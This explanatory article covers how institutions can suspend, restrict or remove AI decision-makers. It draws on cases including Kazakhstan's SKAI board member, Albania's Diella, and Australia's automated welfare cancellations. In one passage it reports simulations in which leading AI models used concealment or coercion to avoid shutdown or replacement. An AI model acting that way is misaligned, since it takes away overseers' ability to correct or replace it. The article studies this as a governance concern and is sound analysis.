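# Removing and replacing AI decision-makers in institutions, and detecting their bias

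## What is an AI decision-maker in an institution, and what does removing one involve?

Institutions mostly use artificial intelligence (AI) as a tool. A staff member asks for a summary or a calculation, reads it and decides what to do. Some institutions have gone further by giving an AI system a seat on a board or in a cabinet, or the power to settle individual cases, such as pension claims, with no person involved. In this sense, an AI decision-maker is a system that an institution has given a role in making its decisions.

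The institution can also take the role back, and sometimes it will have good reason to. The system may do its work badly, exceed its powers, or turn out to have treated one group of people worse than everyone else for years. A human official who is dismissed loses the office and hands in the keys. It is less clear what dismissing an AI system involves, because a company outside the institution may control the software, other institutions may be running the same software, and the system may change from one month to the next while keeping the same name.

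### Three roles

An adviser supplies analysis or recommendations and has no vote. The United Arab Emirates has made this role official. Its prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of all federal entities and government companies, from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*). The Abu Dhabi Media Office now describes it as a member of those boards (*National Artificial Intelligence System*). Other AI advisers have no official title. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that company boards use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. A board can drop an informal adviser quickly, but it has no written standard for judging the adviser's work.

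A voting AI member has a seat and votes alongside the human members. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has had one, called SKAI, since 26 September 2025. SKAI took part in six of its first seven board meetings, according to the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. "AI member" means any AI system with a seat, including the Emirati adviser, which has no vote.

An automated official decides individual cases on the institution's behalf. Nav, Norway's welfare agency, uses automated processing for some applications for child benefit, unemployment benefit, retirement pension and several other payments. The software collects the data, checks them against the criteria in the law, works out whether and for how long the applicant qualifies, and produces the notice of decision. Sometimes it refuses all or part of the application, or alerts a case worker instead. A program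 that follows fixed rules can do all this. It is debatable whether such a program counts as AI, but a wrong refusal denies the applicant money either way.

An important difference among AI decision-makers is how their errors take effect. Bad advice does harm only if people adopt it, though people tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny (automation bias). A bad vote changes the outcome only when the other votes are close. A bad decision by an automated official takes effect directly, and the same fault can recur in every similar case until somebody notices.

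One system can hold more than one role. In an invented example, a mid-sized city's housing-benefit appeals board has nine human members and one AI member, each with one vote. The board hears appeals from tenants who think the city has wrongly refused or cut their benefit. The AI also works as an automated official. On its own, it decides about 1,000 routine claims a month, where the papers are complete and the sum is small. The city's housing department operates the system, and a software company supplies the underlying model, which it also sells to other public bodies. A written charter sets the AI's task, powers and limits, and the grounds for its removal. It reserves complicated claims for human staff and bars the AI from voting on appeals against its own decisions.

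### Malfunction, charter breach and systematic bias

An AI system can go wrong in three ways, any of which can occur without the others. People tend to say that a system has "gone wrong" without saying which they mean.

A malfunction is a failure to perform the task as specified, whatever the cause. The cause could be a software bug, poor data or a user who has found a way to manipulate the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, retell a small case. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. By the end of the month the machine had lost money. Claude had repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Setting prices was within its powers, so the cheap cubes broke no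 limit, and nothing in the account suggests that the losses favoured one kind of customer over another, beyond those who thought to ask. It was simply bad at the job. (Claude also proposed to deliver products in person, in a blue blazer and a red tie. A charter with a rule against misleading staff would have made that a breach as well.)

A charter breach is an act outside the powers or limits that the charter sets, even if the system works exactly as its builders intended. For a public body, the charter includes the statute, which can change. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated scheme, penalises job seekers who fail to meet the conditions of their income support. Until 2022 the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of a person who had persistently failed to meet those conditions without a reasonable excuse. In April 2022 parliament turned that duty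 into a discretion, so somebody had to consider the person's circumstances first. Nobody updated the software, so it kept cancelling payments automatically, and 964 people lost their income support before the head of the responsible department paused the cancellations in July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the cancellations were unlawful and that quality assurance at both agencies involved had missed the error. Checking the software against its old specification would not have revealed it.

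The Australian case is a slightly untidy example, because every error in it went against the claimant, and someone could reasonably call that a bias against a type of case. The appeals board is a clearer example. Suppose nobody built a recusal step into the AI, and it votes on an appeal against its own decision. The AI breaches the charter by voting, even if its vote is correct on the merits and it treats every group of tenants alike.

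Systematic bias is an error or disparity that persistently runs in one direction for a group or type of case, whereas random error has no consistent direction. Suppose the specification for the routine claims allows 50 wrong decisions in every 1,000, and the AI makes 40. It meets its specification and stays within its powers. But 30 of the 40 errors are wrongful refusals of self-employed tenants, who submit only 100 of the 1,000 claims. Their error rate is 30%, compared with about 1.1% for the other 900 claims. If this pattern recurs month after month, the system is biased without malfunctioning. It would also be in breach if the charter required equal error rates.

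People disagree about how best to measure bias, and the legal concept of bias is also difficult to apply to automated systems. Administrative law has long had a rule against biased decision-makers. Huggins (2021) argues that this rule, like much of the surrounding doctrine, developed around human decision-making and does not easily cover the new types of bias that come with opaque automated systems. A self-employed tenant in the invented city could have statistical evidence of bias and still struggle to show that it counts as bias in law.

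Distinguishing the three faults is useful because an investigator has to look in a different place for each. After the Australian failure, according to DEWR (the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations), an independent assurance review checked the IT system against policy and business rules, and a legal review examined whether decision-making was aligned with the law. In the terms used above, these reviews covered malfunction and breach, so a system could pass both and still be biased.

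### The ladder of responses

An institution with a faulty AI system can do more than keep it or scrap it. The table lists the options roughly from mildest to most drastic, using the appeals board as the example.

| Response | What changes | At the appeals board |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding one decision | A person reverses a single outcome; the system keeps all its powers | The board grants a claim that the AI refused |
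| Suspension | The system temporarily loses the power to decide or vote while someone investigates | Staff decide the routine claims for six weeks, and the board sits as nine |
| Restriction of powers | The system keeps its role but loses certain cases or functions | The AI no longer decides claims from self-employed tenants |
| Return to an earlier version | The operator restores a version from before the fault | The department reinstates the version that it ran in spring |
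| Deactivation | The operator stops the system or revokes its access | The AI decides and votes on nothing |
| Replacement | Another system, an earlier version or a person takes the role | The city appoints a tenth human member and hires staff for the claims |

Removal means permanently taking a system out of its role, by deactivating it, replacing it, or doing one and then the other. Returning to an earlier version is, strictly speaking, a kind of replacement, but it has its own row because the seat, the supplier and the charter stay the same, and an operator that has kept the old version may be able to restore it quickly.

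The order is only rough, since a two-week suspension in the busiest month of the year could disrupt the appeals board more than a well-prepared switch to another system. An institution also doesn't have to try each response in turn, because the right one depends on the fault and some responses would not fix some faults.

Overriding a decision corrects only that case. Applicants to Nav have a right to have a case worker assess their application and to appeal against an automated decision. That may be enough for a one-off error, but it's a poor remedy for a persistent fault. If five of the 30 self-employed tenants appeal and win, the other 25 still have no benefit, and there will be 30 more tenants next month.

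Suspension deals with incoming cases only if it covers all of them. In Australia, the department head paused cancellations under one section of the social security law on 4 July 2024, but the system was also cancelling payments under another section. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a further 45 job seekers then received automated cancellations before the department paused those decisions too, on 24 September. An order to suspend "the AI" on the appeals board could fail in the same way if the chair stopped counting its vote but the system kept deciding routine claims. The order has to list each power that the system holds.

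A suspension also needs a way to end. The Ombudsman recommended that cancellations not resume until the department's head was satisfied that the agencies had corrected the errors and had policies, processes and systems in place to keep future cancellations lawful. Without such a condition, a suspension can last so long that it amounts to a removal nobody decided on. The operator itself imposed the Australian pause, and in DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report*, the department's head describes taking several actions to pause decisions over the past year. An operator can act quickly because it controls the system, but it may have to admit its own mistake to do so. In this case, the Ombudsman found a significant delay between the discovery of the error and the pause.

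Restricting the system's powers suits a fault that affects an identifiable group, such as self-employed tenants, but works badly when nobody can tell in advance which cases will go wrong. Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version was sound. It would not have helped in the Australian case, since any version from before 2022 would have applied the same superseded rule.

The milder steps exist largely because nobody knows whether a complaint is justified when it first arrives. An institution can remove a system that was working properly (a wrongful removal) or keep one it should have removed (a missed fault). Suspension limits the harm of a missed fault while the institution assesses the complaint, and the institution can reverse it if the complaint proves unfounded.

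### How this differs from removing a person

A human board member is one person with one history, and when she leaves she takes her judgement with her. Little of this is true of software.

Several organisations share control of an AI decision-maker. Gardhouse and colleagues examine how the European Union's AI Act divides obligations among the company that provides the model, the company that builds a system on that model and the deployer that uses the system. They argue that AI agents, systems that act over long stretches with little supervision, worsen the gaps in what each party knows. On the appeals board, the nine human members might vote to remove the AI, but only the housing department can revoke its access, and only the supplier may know what changed in the model last month. A human member who faces dismissal can speak in her own defence, whereas the AI's defenders will be the department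 that chose it and the company that sells it, both of which have their own interests in the outcome.

An operator can copy an AI system, so shutting down one copy may leave others running. A supplier can also update a model without changing its name, and unless the contract requires notice, the institution may never learn of the change. Evidence about one version may therefore not apply to another. Bad decisions made in March may have come from a version that no longer runs, and a test that finds no problems in June shows little about a version that arrives in July. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. They think this assumption can easily fail for agents that can act and adapt on their own.

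The same AI system may also be used in many institutions at once. The Emirati government, for example, announced one national system for a range of boards. An incompetent human director affects only the boards she sits on, but a fault in a shared system gives all its users a reason to check for it, although it may not appear everywhere. Good results at one institution are also limited evidence of how the system will perform at another. When Anthropic repeated its vending-machine experiment with improved models and better oversight tools, the results in its own offices improved substantially. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. If one institution removes a shared system, the others will still be using it.

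Dismissing a person often depends on what she knew and intended. An AI system offers little of either to examine, and Huggins notes that the law has trouble even before that question arises, because courts have treated a human mental process as a mark of a valid decision, while many automated decisions involve little or no human input. Software is easier to investigate than a person in one respect, though. An operator that has kept the exact version and the original files can run last year's cases again, whereas a human official can't erase her memory of an old case and decide it afresh.

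### Seat, instructions, version, model

Suppose that the appeals board resolves, by whatever majority it needs, to "remove the AI". The resolution could refer to at least four things.

Removing an AI decision-maker could mean removing its seat on the board. The board goes back to nine members, and the AI no longer votes on appeals. It still decides 1,000 routine claims a month, because its authority to decide them did not come from the seat.

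It could refer to the instructions the department wrote for how the model should handle a claim. Perhaps they tell the model to treat a missing payslip as missing income. Self-employed people don't get payslips, so this one line might cause most of the wrongful refusals. The department could rewrite it in a day and keep everything else.

It could refer to the version, if the trouble began with an update, or to the model itself, in which case the city changes supplier. Even then, the refusals may well start again if the department gives the new model the old instructions, which include the line about payslips.

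Parts of real systems can also be removed or replaced separately. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a system that is based on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, runs on a supercomputer belonging to one of the fund's portfolio companies, and analyses board decisions going back to 2008. Samruk-Kazyna also uses the name SKAI for many other AI assistants, in areas such as procurement, finance and human resources. The board could lose its AI member while the fund kept all those assistants, or the fund could replace the language model without formally changing the board seat.

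The safest definition of removal is based on the role, which consists of the powers the institution granted. The institution can identify and withdraw those powers, but it may have no control over the model and no way to see which version is running. Under this definition, a change of instructions, version or model is a repair if the system keeps its powers throughout, and part of a replacement if a different system takes them over. The line between repair and replacement will sometimes be unclear, especially when the system in the role keeps the same name. A charter can reduce the doubt by recording which model, version and instructions the institution approved, and by treating any unapproved change as grounds for suspension.

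## Who has the legal power to remove an AI official?

If removing an AI official means withdrawing its powers, the obvious candidate to do so is whoever granted them. Two governments have that power over well-publicised AI officials, a board member in Kazakhstan and a "virtual minister" in Albania. But Albanian courts rejected requests from opposition members of parliament and an actor to act against the virtual minister. In Kazakhstan, a lawyer has argued that company law doesn't allow software to sit on a board, but very few people are able to bring that argument before a judge.

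### Kazakhstan's board member

The government of Kazakhstan, the only shareholder of Samruk-Kazyna, chooses the fund's board. It elected SKAI, one of the board's eight members, in September 2025. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, members serve terms of up to three years, and re-election depends on a satisfactory performance review.

The term can also end early. Samruk-Kazyna reviews its board every year, with an independent consultant at least once every three years, and the results inform decisions about ending a member's powers early. Yerbolat Dossayev, a human member, joined the board in December 2025 while he was deputy head of the presidential administration. He lost that job under a presidential decree of 25 March 2026, and the fund gives this as the reason his board powers ended early, although he had also missed all three board meetings held between his election and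 the end of the year, compared with one of seven for SKAI.

The government could presumably end SKAI's membership early too. SKAI has no government job to lose, so a poor performance review is a more likely trigger. The 2025 review would not have helped much, because it was a questionnaire for the board, its committees and the corporate secretary's staff. Colleagues can say whether they found an AI member useful but may not know whether its analysis was sound.

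Ending a membership is also a slow way to deal with a fault that appears the day before a vote. Samruk-Kazyna's description of how its board works includes no rule for a malfunction, such as who may stop counting SKAI's vote or who would investigate. The fund's charter or its regulations on the board may contain one. The closest published rule is that a member with a conflict of interest doesn't vote on the matter, and the minutes record this. That rule applies only to the matter in question, and it relies on members to declare their own conflicts. If the board were deciding on the portfolio company whose supercomputer runs SKAI, a person would probably have to declare the conflict for SKAI.

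The fund's staff could presumably switch SKAI off without waiting for the government. SKAI would then still be an elected board member but unable to take part, like a human director in hospital. Only the government could give the seat to someone else.

### Can software be a director?

The government would have nothing to revoke if its election of SKAI was never valid. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, sets out the case that it was invalid, but says he does not aim to settle whether the appointment was legal.

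The argument that SKAI cannot legally sit on Samruk-Kazyna's board of directors rests on two statutes. Samruk-Kazyna has its own law, the Fund Law, but under Article 2(3) the general law on joint-stock companies still applies to the fund's group unless the Fund Law provides otherwise. Article 54(1) of the companies law allows only natural persons, meaning human beings, to be directors. The Fund Law sets no criteria of its own for board members, so this rule excludes SKAI.

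The fund replied to this objection in a letter to the Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders. It cited Article 8(1) of the Fund Law, under which the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. The fund apparently takes this to mean that the shareholder may elect anyone or anything. Ospanov answers that the article specifies who elects the members but not who is eligible. If it overrode the companies law, the government might also be able to elect another company as a director, which Kazakhstan's domestic company law doesn't recognise.

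Ospanov's argument is stronger. The fund itself says, in describing its board, that its criteria for selecting directors follow the companies law, so the most basic criterion in that law presumably applies too. A court could still disagree, particularly if it thought that the Fund Law was meant to give the government full discretion.

It is unclear what kind of director SKAI is. According to Ospanov, Samruk-Kazyna told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that the government had elected SKAI as an independent director. The fund now counts four independent directors, all of them human, and lists SKAI only as a member. The companies law also uses the word "person" in its rules on independent directors, so calling SKAI independent does not strengthen the argument that it can legally be a director.

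### Votes that may not count

Ospanov worries mainly about decisions the board makes with SKAI taking part. The board sets the terms of large bond issues and approves the purchase or sale of stakes of 10% or more in other companies. If a court overturned one of these decisions, investors could lose money.

The trouble is most likely to start with absentee voting, in which members send in ballots instead of meeting. Sixteen of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 took this form. Under Article 58(4) of the companies law, an absentee decision is valid only if the ballots that arrive on time make up a quorum, the minimum number of members needed for a valid vote. SKAI cannot sign a ballot, so somebody must sign for it. But Article 54(1) forbids directors to delegate their work, and a court might regard the signature as delegation.

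Suppose, for illustration, that the quorum is five and the board receives five ballots, including SKAI's. If SKAI's ballot doesn't count, only four valid ballots remain and the decision fails, even if all four directors agreed. Excluding SKAI's ballot could also change the result when there are enough valid ballots without it. The board decides by simple majority, so a four-to-three vote with SKAI on the winning side would become a tie.

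Removing SKAI would not repair these past votes, and challenging them would also be difficult. Under Article 58, a director who was absent or voted against a decision can challenge it if the board broke the rules in adopting it. A shareholder can challenge an unlawful decision that harms the shareholder or the company. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which elected SKAI, so a challenge would most likely have to come from a human director willing to sue over the government's choice. Investors who hold the fund's bonds have no right to challenge under the article. Ospanov advises those making deals with the group to get written promises of compensation in case a court strikes down a decision because of SKAI's part in it.

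### Albania's virtual minister

Albania launched Diella in January 2025 as an AI assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. The actor Anila Bisha provided its face and voice. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as part of his new cabinet.

Diella, Albania's virtual minister for artificial intelligence, has a narrower legal basis than that title suggests. A presidential decree of 12 September appointed Rama as prime minister, and a second on 15 September appointed the Council of Ministers, Albania's cabinet. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that both decrees also made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella. Rama relied on this wording when he gave Diella the floor in parliament, explaining that the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella"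 speaks in the Assembly*. The speech that followed included a complaint that people had called Diella unconstitutional.

Diella's duties as a minister are surprisingly hard to establish. The Constitutional Court later described it as a tool for processing data in public procurement and tenders, but the government's description, which JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reproduces, doesn't mention procurement. It lists 972,000 interactions up to September 2025 and a digital seal on 36,000 documents, which is the work of an online assistant. For the ministerial role, it lists broad aims such as making public services more accessible and digitising state documents. Anyone who wanted Diella removed for bad procurement decisions would first have to show that it had made any procurement decisions.

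The actress Anila Bisha, whose image was used for Diella's avatar, was the first to ask a court to stop Diella. Her contract ran until the end of 2025 and allowed the use of her image only for the e-Albania assistant, according to NOA's *Aktorja Anila Bisha padit Këshillin e Ministrave dhe AKSHI-n për ‘Diellën’* (2026). She sued the Council of Ministers, the prime minister, the state's information technology agency (AKSHI) and a private company for €1 million in damages, and asked the court to suspend the avatar's use until it decided the case. The government denied any misuse. In 24 Ore's *Aktorja Anila Bisha kërkoi të pezullohet “Diella”, reagon qeveria*, a government spokeswoman called the claim baseless but said that it was for the court to decide.

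On 23 February 2026 the Administrative Court of Tirana refused to suspend Diella. Reports differ on whether it also rejected the damages claim. NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi, Gjykata Administrative rrëzon* (2026) says it did, whereas Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha* reports only that the court refused to suspend Diella while the case continued. The second account is more plausible, since a ruling on a temporary measure would not normally settle the damages.

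Even if Bisha had won completely, Diella might have stayed in office. Bisha's complaint was about her face and voice, so the government could have complied by giving the same software a different face and voice. A person with a private right over one part of an AI official may be able to force a change to that part without being able to remove the official.

### Why the Constitutional Court found no minister to remove

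Thirty-nine MPs of the opposition Democratic Party made a more direct challenge, asking the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the two decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law. They also argued that Diella did not meet the constitutional requirements for a minister.

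The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026, without deciding whether the arrangement was constitutional, and published its full reasons on 9 November. Article 131 of the constitution lists the kinds of case the court may hear, and the majority found that the request did not qualify under any of the three headings it considered. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the court's announcement, which discusses each heading in turn.

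The court can review normative acts, meaning general rules. The passages about Diella did not qualify because they are addressed only to the prime minister and, the court found, create no new powers or structures by themselves.

The Constitutional Court can also settle disputes between branches of the state over their powers. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges thought the complaint about the president might amount to such a dispute. But the MPs could not bring it, because they had not shown that the decrees took away any power belonging to them as a group. It seems that a body that did lose one of its powers could still bring a case, if such a body exists.

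Finally, the court can examine whether a constitutional office-holder was eligible for the post. The MPs argued on this ground that Diella could not be a minister, but the argument failed because there was no office-holder for the court to assess. In the judgment, as quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described the virtual minister as an AI program with no legal capacity and no ability to act independently. The eligibility rules apply to people who hold office, and the decrees had not made Diella a member of the Council of Ministers. The judges added that Diella was not a ministry either, since it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own.

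The MPs had said that Diella could not be a minister, and the Albanian court more or less agreed. It treated Diella's title as having no legal effect, so it found no appointment to annul. Ospanov also starts from the fact that SKAI is not a person, but he reaches the opposite practical result. Kazakhstan's fund lists SKAI as an elected member of the board, so there is a real seat, and the natural-person rule becomes an argument against SKAI's election.

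Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have heard the case in full and struck the provisions down. In their view, a minister has to be a natural person who takes political and legal responsibility for decisions, and presenting Diella as one is more than a question of image. They have a point, because people who deal with the government may reasonably assume that a minister for artificial intelligence decides things. The majority responded that AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that responsibility stays with the official to whom the law gives the power. That should let a company that loses a tender because of Diella's analysis hold the responsible official to account, but the title is still misleading.

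A third judge agreed with the result but thought the majority should have stopped once it found that the decrees contained no general rule. He argued that the MPs had not asked for a ruling under the other headings, and that deciding those questions anyway could make it harder for later applicants to reach the court, because the matter might already be settled. If he is right, the MPs' defeat may hinder other people who want to challenge Diella.

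Diella's appointment and operation remain in force, as Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) reports. But the ruling did not confirm the appointment as constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* notes. A headline in 24 Ore overstates the ruling by presenting the creation of the platform as a power of the prime minister, a finding that the article itself does not report.

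The judgment also includes general guidance on AI in public administration. Radio Nacional reports that public bodies must have a clear legal framework and human oversight, guard against discrimination and algorithmic bias, and be able to suspend a system if its data are at risk of manipulation or compromise. That condition doesn't cover a system that performs badly while its data are secure. The guidance, as reported, also doesn't specify who should have the power to suspend a system.

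The prime minister most likely has the power to remove Diella. The decrees make him responsible for running it, which seems to include switching it off. Because the court found that Diella is not a member of the Council of Ministers, the formal steps for dismissing a minister presumably don't apply. Rama could probably retire Diella by instructing the people who operate it, though the wording of the decrees would remain until the president changed it.

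### When the law requires someone to act

The governments of Kazakhstan and Albania can remove their AI officials, but nothing reported in either case obliges them to. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties on the suppliers and deployers of AI systems for uses it classes as high-risk, and it gives powers to a public regulator. These uses include deciding whether people are eligible for essential public benefits.

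Suppose the invented housing-benefit appeals board from earlier is in an EU city, and the AI that decides routine claims keeps refusing self-employed tenants who qualify. Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, if the software company has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, depending on the fault. It must also tell the city.

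Article 26(5) requires the city itself to monitor the system. If the city has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform both the supplier and the regulator. The housing department could not wait for the supplier to confirm the fault. Slowness alone would not meet this test, but a pattern of refusals against one group might well do so if it amounted to discrimination.

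Article 79 covers cases where neither of them does enough. The regulator, called a market surveillance authority, can investigate a system that presents such a risk. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company still fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system on the national market.

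These provisions cover the system and its use, but not the AI's seat on the appeals board. A regulator could force the claims software off the market, but the board would still have to decide what to do about its tenth member. A system like SKAI, which votes on bond issues and acquisitions, would probably not count as high-risk. The duties on suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems do not apply yet, so for now a city in this position would have to rely on its charter, its contract with the supplier and other law.

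### Who can act in each case

The table lists the options for the two real systems and the invented one. Several entries are inferences from the rules above, because nobody has yet removed SKAI or Diella.

| | SKAI | Diella | AI on the invented appeals board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointer | The government can end its membership early | The prime minister can probably retire it | The body that the charter names can end its role |
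| Operator | The fund's staff can switch it off, but the seat remains | The staff who run it can stop it, presumably on the prime minister's instruction | The housing department can revoke its access, and would have to suspend risky use once the EU duty applies |
| Supplier | Whoever provides the language model or the computing power could withhold it, if the contract allows | The same | The software company would have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant system once the EU duty applies |
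| Regulator | No specific power has come up in the case | No specific power has come up in the case | The market surveillance authority can order corrective action or withdrawal under Article 79 |
| Court | An absent or outvoted director can challenge a board decision | The Constitutional Court turned away the MPs, and the administrative court refused the actor a suspension | A tenant can challenge a decision |

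In both real cases, the person best placed to remove the AI official has a stake in keeping it. Kazakhstan's prime minister leads the government that elected SKAI and chairs the board it sits on. Rama announced Diella himself and would be the one to admit that it had failed. Either man may still act if the fault is serious enough, but a director or an MP who spots a problem first has no obvious way to force him to act.

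## What should count as grounds for removal, and who should judge them?

The person who can remove an AI official may have reasons to keep one that fails, as in Albania and Kazakhstan, or to remove one that works well. On the invented appeals board, the housing department that operates the AI also pays the benefit when a tenant wins. Suppose the AI correctly votes for the tenant in a run of close appeals, and the city has to pay out a large sum. A department that can remove the AI whenever it likes could remove it because of those correct votes. But if removal takes two years of hearings, an AI that wrongly refuses 30 self-employed tenants a month will have refused 720 by the end.

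Making removal harder or easier reduces one of these errors but increases the other. A charter can reduce both if it states which reasons justify removal and lets somebody other than the department judge whether they apply.

### Removal at will and removal for cause

Institutions have the same problem with human decision-makers. Under removal at will, the appointer can dismiss an official for any reason or none, while removal for cause requires a ground that the rules recognise, such as neglect of duty. Americans have argued about which is better since 1789, and the US Supreme Court decided two cases on it on 29 June 2026.

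Congress set up the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 to prevent unfair competition. By law, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another commissioner without alleging any of these. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three that the restriction was unconstitutional, and overruled the 1935 decision that had allowed it.

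The majority argued mainly that the president must be able to dismiss commissioners, because they use power that the constitution gives to him and voters can hold only him responsible for it. The majority also doubted that protected officials are really independent, since they often end up deferring to Congress instead. Justice Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that some decisions, such as those on nuclear energy and workplace safety, should depend on expertise and the public good as well as on who is in office. Citing the 1935 decision, she argued that nobody can count on an official to resist a person who may dismiss him at any moment. Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried that a business out of favour with the White House could now face pressure from several agencies at once. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause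 Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will.

The other case, *Trump v. Cook* (2026), went the opposite way. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay while her lawsuit continues, and upheld the rule that a president needs cause to remove a governor. The majority relied heavily on the history of independent central banking in the United States. It did not fully define "cause", but it set a substantial threshold that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The cause must show that the governor is unfit for the post, and must not be a way to get a replacement the president likes better. Otherwise a president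 could use any past misstep as a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted. The court also held that Cook should have had notice of the charges and a chance to answer them.

Whether Trump can ultimately remove Cook is still undecided because the lower courts have yet to establish the facts. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes her case as the only exception so far to the rule in Slaughter's case. Justice Barrett, dissenting, saw serious tension between the two decisions, and it is hard to disagree with her. Both decisions are based on the American constitution, so they don't settle any question about software on a city board, but the arguments about accountability and independence are useful there too.

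### Tenure without a career

Some of the reasons for protecting officials from removal don't apply to software. Cook's term runs until 2038, and one appeals judge thought she had a property interest in her position. An AI member has no salary or reputation to lose. Secure terms may also help persuade able people to leave good jobs for public office, but an AI member doesn't have to be recruited this way.

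The argument about fear is harder to dismiss, because the prospect of removal may affect how an AI member votes even though the AI has no income to lose. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point to controlled simulations in which leading AI models resorted to concealment or coercion to avoid shutdown or replacement. They caution that these simulations do not establish how common such behaviour is in real use. This evidence is too weak to conclude that an AI on a benefits board will vote to save its seat, but a charter shouldn't assume that the prospect of removal has no effect.

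A more ordinary worry is the company that supplies the AI. If the housing department can cancel the contract at will, the supplier has a reason to make the next version a little less generous to tenants. Nobody at the department has to ask for this if the supplier notices which votes annoy its customer.

The department could also get the votes it wants without frightening anyone, by running five candidate systems on last year's appeals and installing the one that finds for the city most often. An appointer who wants a compliant human member has to guess from candidates' careers and interviews, and the person he picks may later prove independent. Software is easier to test, and the department can repeat the test whenever it dislikes the current system's decisions. The ease of selecting a compliant system seems a better reason to protect an AI member than anything to do with its motives.

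On the other side, the argument from accountability is stronger for an AI than for a person. A human board member can explain herself to a court and be penalized, but an AI can't be punished in any useful sense. A person therefore has to answer for what the AI does, and it would be unfair to blame her for a system she had no power to stop.

The right rule therefore depends on the role. An institution can drop an adviser at will, since the adviser decides nothing. The housing department should also be able to stop the AI from deciding routine claims at any time, because the department answers for those claims and has staff who can take them over. But removing the AI from its seat on the appeals board should require cause, because the board judges the department. James Madison made a similar distinction in 1789, in a passage that the dissenters in Slaughter's case cite. He thought there might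 be strong reasons why a Treasury official whose work was partly judicial should not serve at the pleasure of the executive.

The city might also want to replace an AI member because a better system has become available. This would be less harsh than dismissing a competent human judge for a slightly better applicant, because nobody owes an AI a career. The charter could give the seat a fixed term of, say, two years. The city would need grounds to remove the AI during the term, but could replace it at the end without alleging any fault, provided that it published a comparison of the old and new systems on the same cases.

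### From vague clauses to testable ones

"Inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance" would be poor grounds for removing an AI. What counts as neglect of duty by software is unclear, and people who want the AI gone will read the words more broadly than people who want to keep it. A testable ground specifies a measure, a limit, a period and a response. The table shows three vague clauses rewritten this way for the appeals board, one for each kind of fault, with invented numbers.

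| Vague clause | Measure | Limit | Period | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI shall be accurate | Share of wrong decisions in a random monthly sample of 200 routine claims, which staff decide again without seeing the AI's answers | 5% | Two months in a row | Staff take over routine claims while the review board investigates |
| The AI shall stay within its powers | Number of votes on appeals against its own decisions, and of decisions on claims reserved for staff, according to the log | None | Every day | The AI immediately loses the power that it misused, and people reconsider each affected case |
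| The AI shall treat tenants fairly | Share of claims wrongly refused in each group that the charter names, such as the self-employed | Twice the share for other tenants | Three months taken together | Staff decide that group's claims while the review board looks for the cause |

The first clause depends on staff forming the second opinion independently, because those who can see the AI's answer may simply agree with it. Staff also have to apply the law as it stands that month, or they would miss a fault like the Australian one.

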